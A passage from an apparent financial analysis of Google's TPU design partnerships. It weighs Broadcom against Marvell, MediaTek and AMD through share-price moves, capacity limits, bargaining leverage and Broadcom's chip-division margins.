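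Marvell closed at $237, so the rise added about $18.6 billion to its value. Broadcom almost certainly lost more than that. Its loss would have been larger if the company was worth over about $400 billion, which is less than seven years of its operating profit at the rate reported in June. Investors therefore didn't just move the expected profit on some chips from one company to the other. They may have feared that Broadcom would have to cut its prices or lose further orders, or had unrelated reasons to sell that day.

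Broadcom's shares had already fallen about 20% from their record by mid-July, partly because investors feared that MediaTek was taking TPU orders. Morgan Stanley considered those fears overdone and still saw Broadcom as one of the main beneficiaries of AI spending, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026). The fall on 19 August may reflect this earlier worry about losing orders, revived by the Marvell news.

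Marvell's shares lost nearly all of their gain within nine days, although the terms of the agreement hadn't changed. They had closed at about $215.75 the day before the disclosure and closed at $216.62 on 28 August, after Murphy's cautious remarks about timing. Share prices can show that investors regarded the news as good for Marvell and bad for Broadcom, but not how many chips Google will order from either.

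### Has Google begun to replace Broadcom?

Wallstreetcn's April headline about an "accelerating shift away from Broadcom" is the strongest version of this view. Macquarie more cautiously describes Broadcom gradually losing part of the work. If Kuo's survey is right, Broadcom will ship around 4 million TPUs in 2027, the year by which Google executives had discussed dropping it.

Google has not replaced Broadcom. It has not released a TPU generation without Broadcom, and its purchases from Broadcom are not falling. Broadcom makes the current inference chip and has an agreement for future generations. Macquarie's version fits the evidence better than replacement does, because MediaTek has already taken over a large part of the work on the training chip and will probably expand its share.

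The Marvell agreement is little evidence so far that Google is replacing Broadcom, since it's unclear whether the deal includes a TPU. The evidence would be much stronger if Google gave Marvell the successor to TPU 8i, because Broadcom would lose a product it now makes in the millions.

### Is Google adding capacity?

William Kerwin, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, said the August deal was a huge win for Marvell. He saw it mainly as a way for Google to widen the supply that supports its growth, not as a replacement for Broadcom. Tan gave a similar explanation in June, although he has an obvious interest in presenting lost designs as a side effect of growth.

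Broadcom's expected shortage of chips in 2027 supports Kerwin's view. Google's need for chips is growing so fast that a second or third partner can win a lot of work while Broadcom's sales keep rising.

A new design partner doesn't automatically bring new factory space or memory. If Marvell used packaging that Google could otherwise have had through Broadcom, its chips would replace some of Broadcom's without increasing Google's total. Marvell adds manufacturing capacity only where it has reserved its own supplies or uses another factory, as it would for the network chip that Intel reportedly may make.

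Marvell clearly gives Google access to more engineers. Futurum points out that Broadcom's design capacity is committed to successive TPU generations, while Marvell already had products for memory expansion, storage and near-memory processing. Google wants to release more kinds of chips each year, and one partner would struggle to design them all. Kerwin's interpretation is therefore more convincing for engineering than for manufacturing, and it fits the list of products better than the idea that Marvell is replacing Broadcom.

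### Does Google have more bargaining power?

Futurum also argued that the deal gives Google "a second source and pricing power over Broadcom". But MediaTek was already the second source, so Marvell would be the third. The Next Web made a similar argument in April, comparing Google to a carmaker that uses several parts suppliers so that none can dictate terms.

Google's bargaining power depends on how much business it could really take away:

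credible threat = the smaller of (purchases not yet promised to Broadcom) and (what rivals could supply)

Suppose Google plans to buy $50 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom and has committed to $30 billion. It can threaten to move at most $20 billion to its other partners. If those partners could supply only $5 billion more, Broadcom knows that Google can't move more than that. The April agreement reduces the amount Google is free to move, and the shortage of packaging and memory reduces the amount its other partners could supply.

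MediaTek is the main reason to think the second number is growing. It could have 150,000 CoWoS wafers by 2027, which at about 20 packages per wafer would be enough for 3 million TPUs, half of Morgan Stanley's estimate for the year. MediaTek's design also has to arrive on time and perform well, but a company with chips in production is a more serious threat to Broadcom than one whose chips may not ship until 2028 or later.

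AMD, which makes both ordinary processors and AI chips, may become another option. 郑 mentions rumours that Google would invite AMD to help develop the tenth-generation TPU, but names no source for them. The timing is plausible, because Google has recently released one generation a year, so the tenth might come in 2028 or 2029. With two to three years of development, Google would have to choose a partner about now. AMD also has related work under way, having agreed in February to supply Meta with partly customised AI chips. The AMD processors in TPU 8tx are weaker evidence of a partnership, since they are ordinary host processors and AMD didn't have to design any part of the TPU to supply them.

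Even a rumour like this could help Google in price talks over future generations, if Broadcom believed it.

If Google had already forced Broadcom to lower its prices, Broadcom's profit margins might show it. The chip division's gross margin did fall, from about 70% in the quarter reported in June to about 67% in the one reported in September. However, custom accelerators earn less than Broadcom's other chips, and their part of the division's sales rose from roughly 43% to 59% in the same period. With the earlier estimates of a 61% margin on accelerators and 75% on everything else, this change alone would lower the overall margin:

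June: 0.43 × 61% + 0.57 × 75% ≈ 69%

September: 0.59 × 61% + 0.41 × 75% ≈ 67%

The change in product mix therefore explains about two of the three percentage points. The rest could come from rounding in the published figures or from memory prices, which Broadcom names as a further pressure on its margins in Statement Dog's transcript. There is no clear sign of a discount for Google, but a discount of a few percentage points would be hard to see among sales to Anthropic and other customers. Google may also have won better terms for the ninth generation, which would affect Broadcom's margins only once those chips ship.
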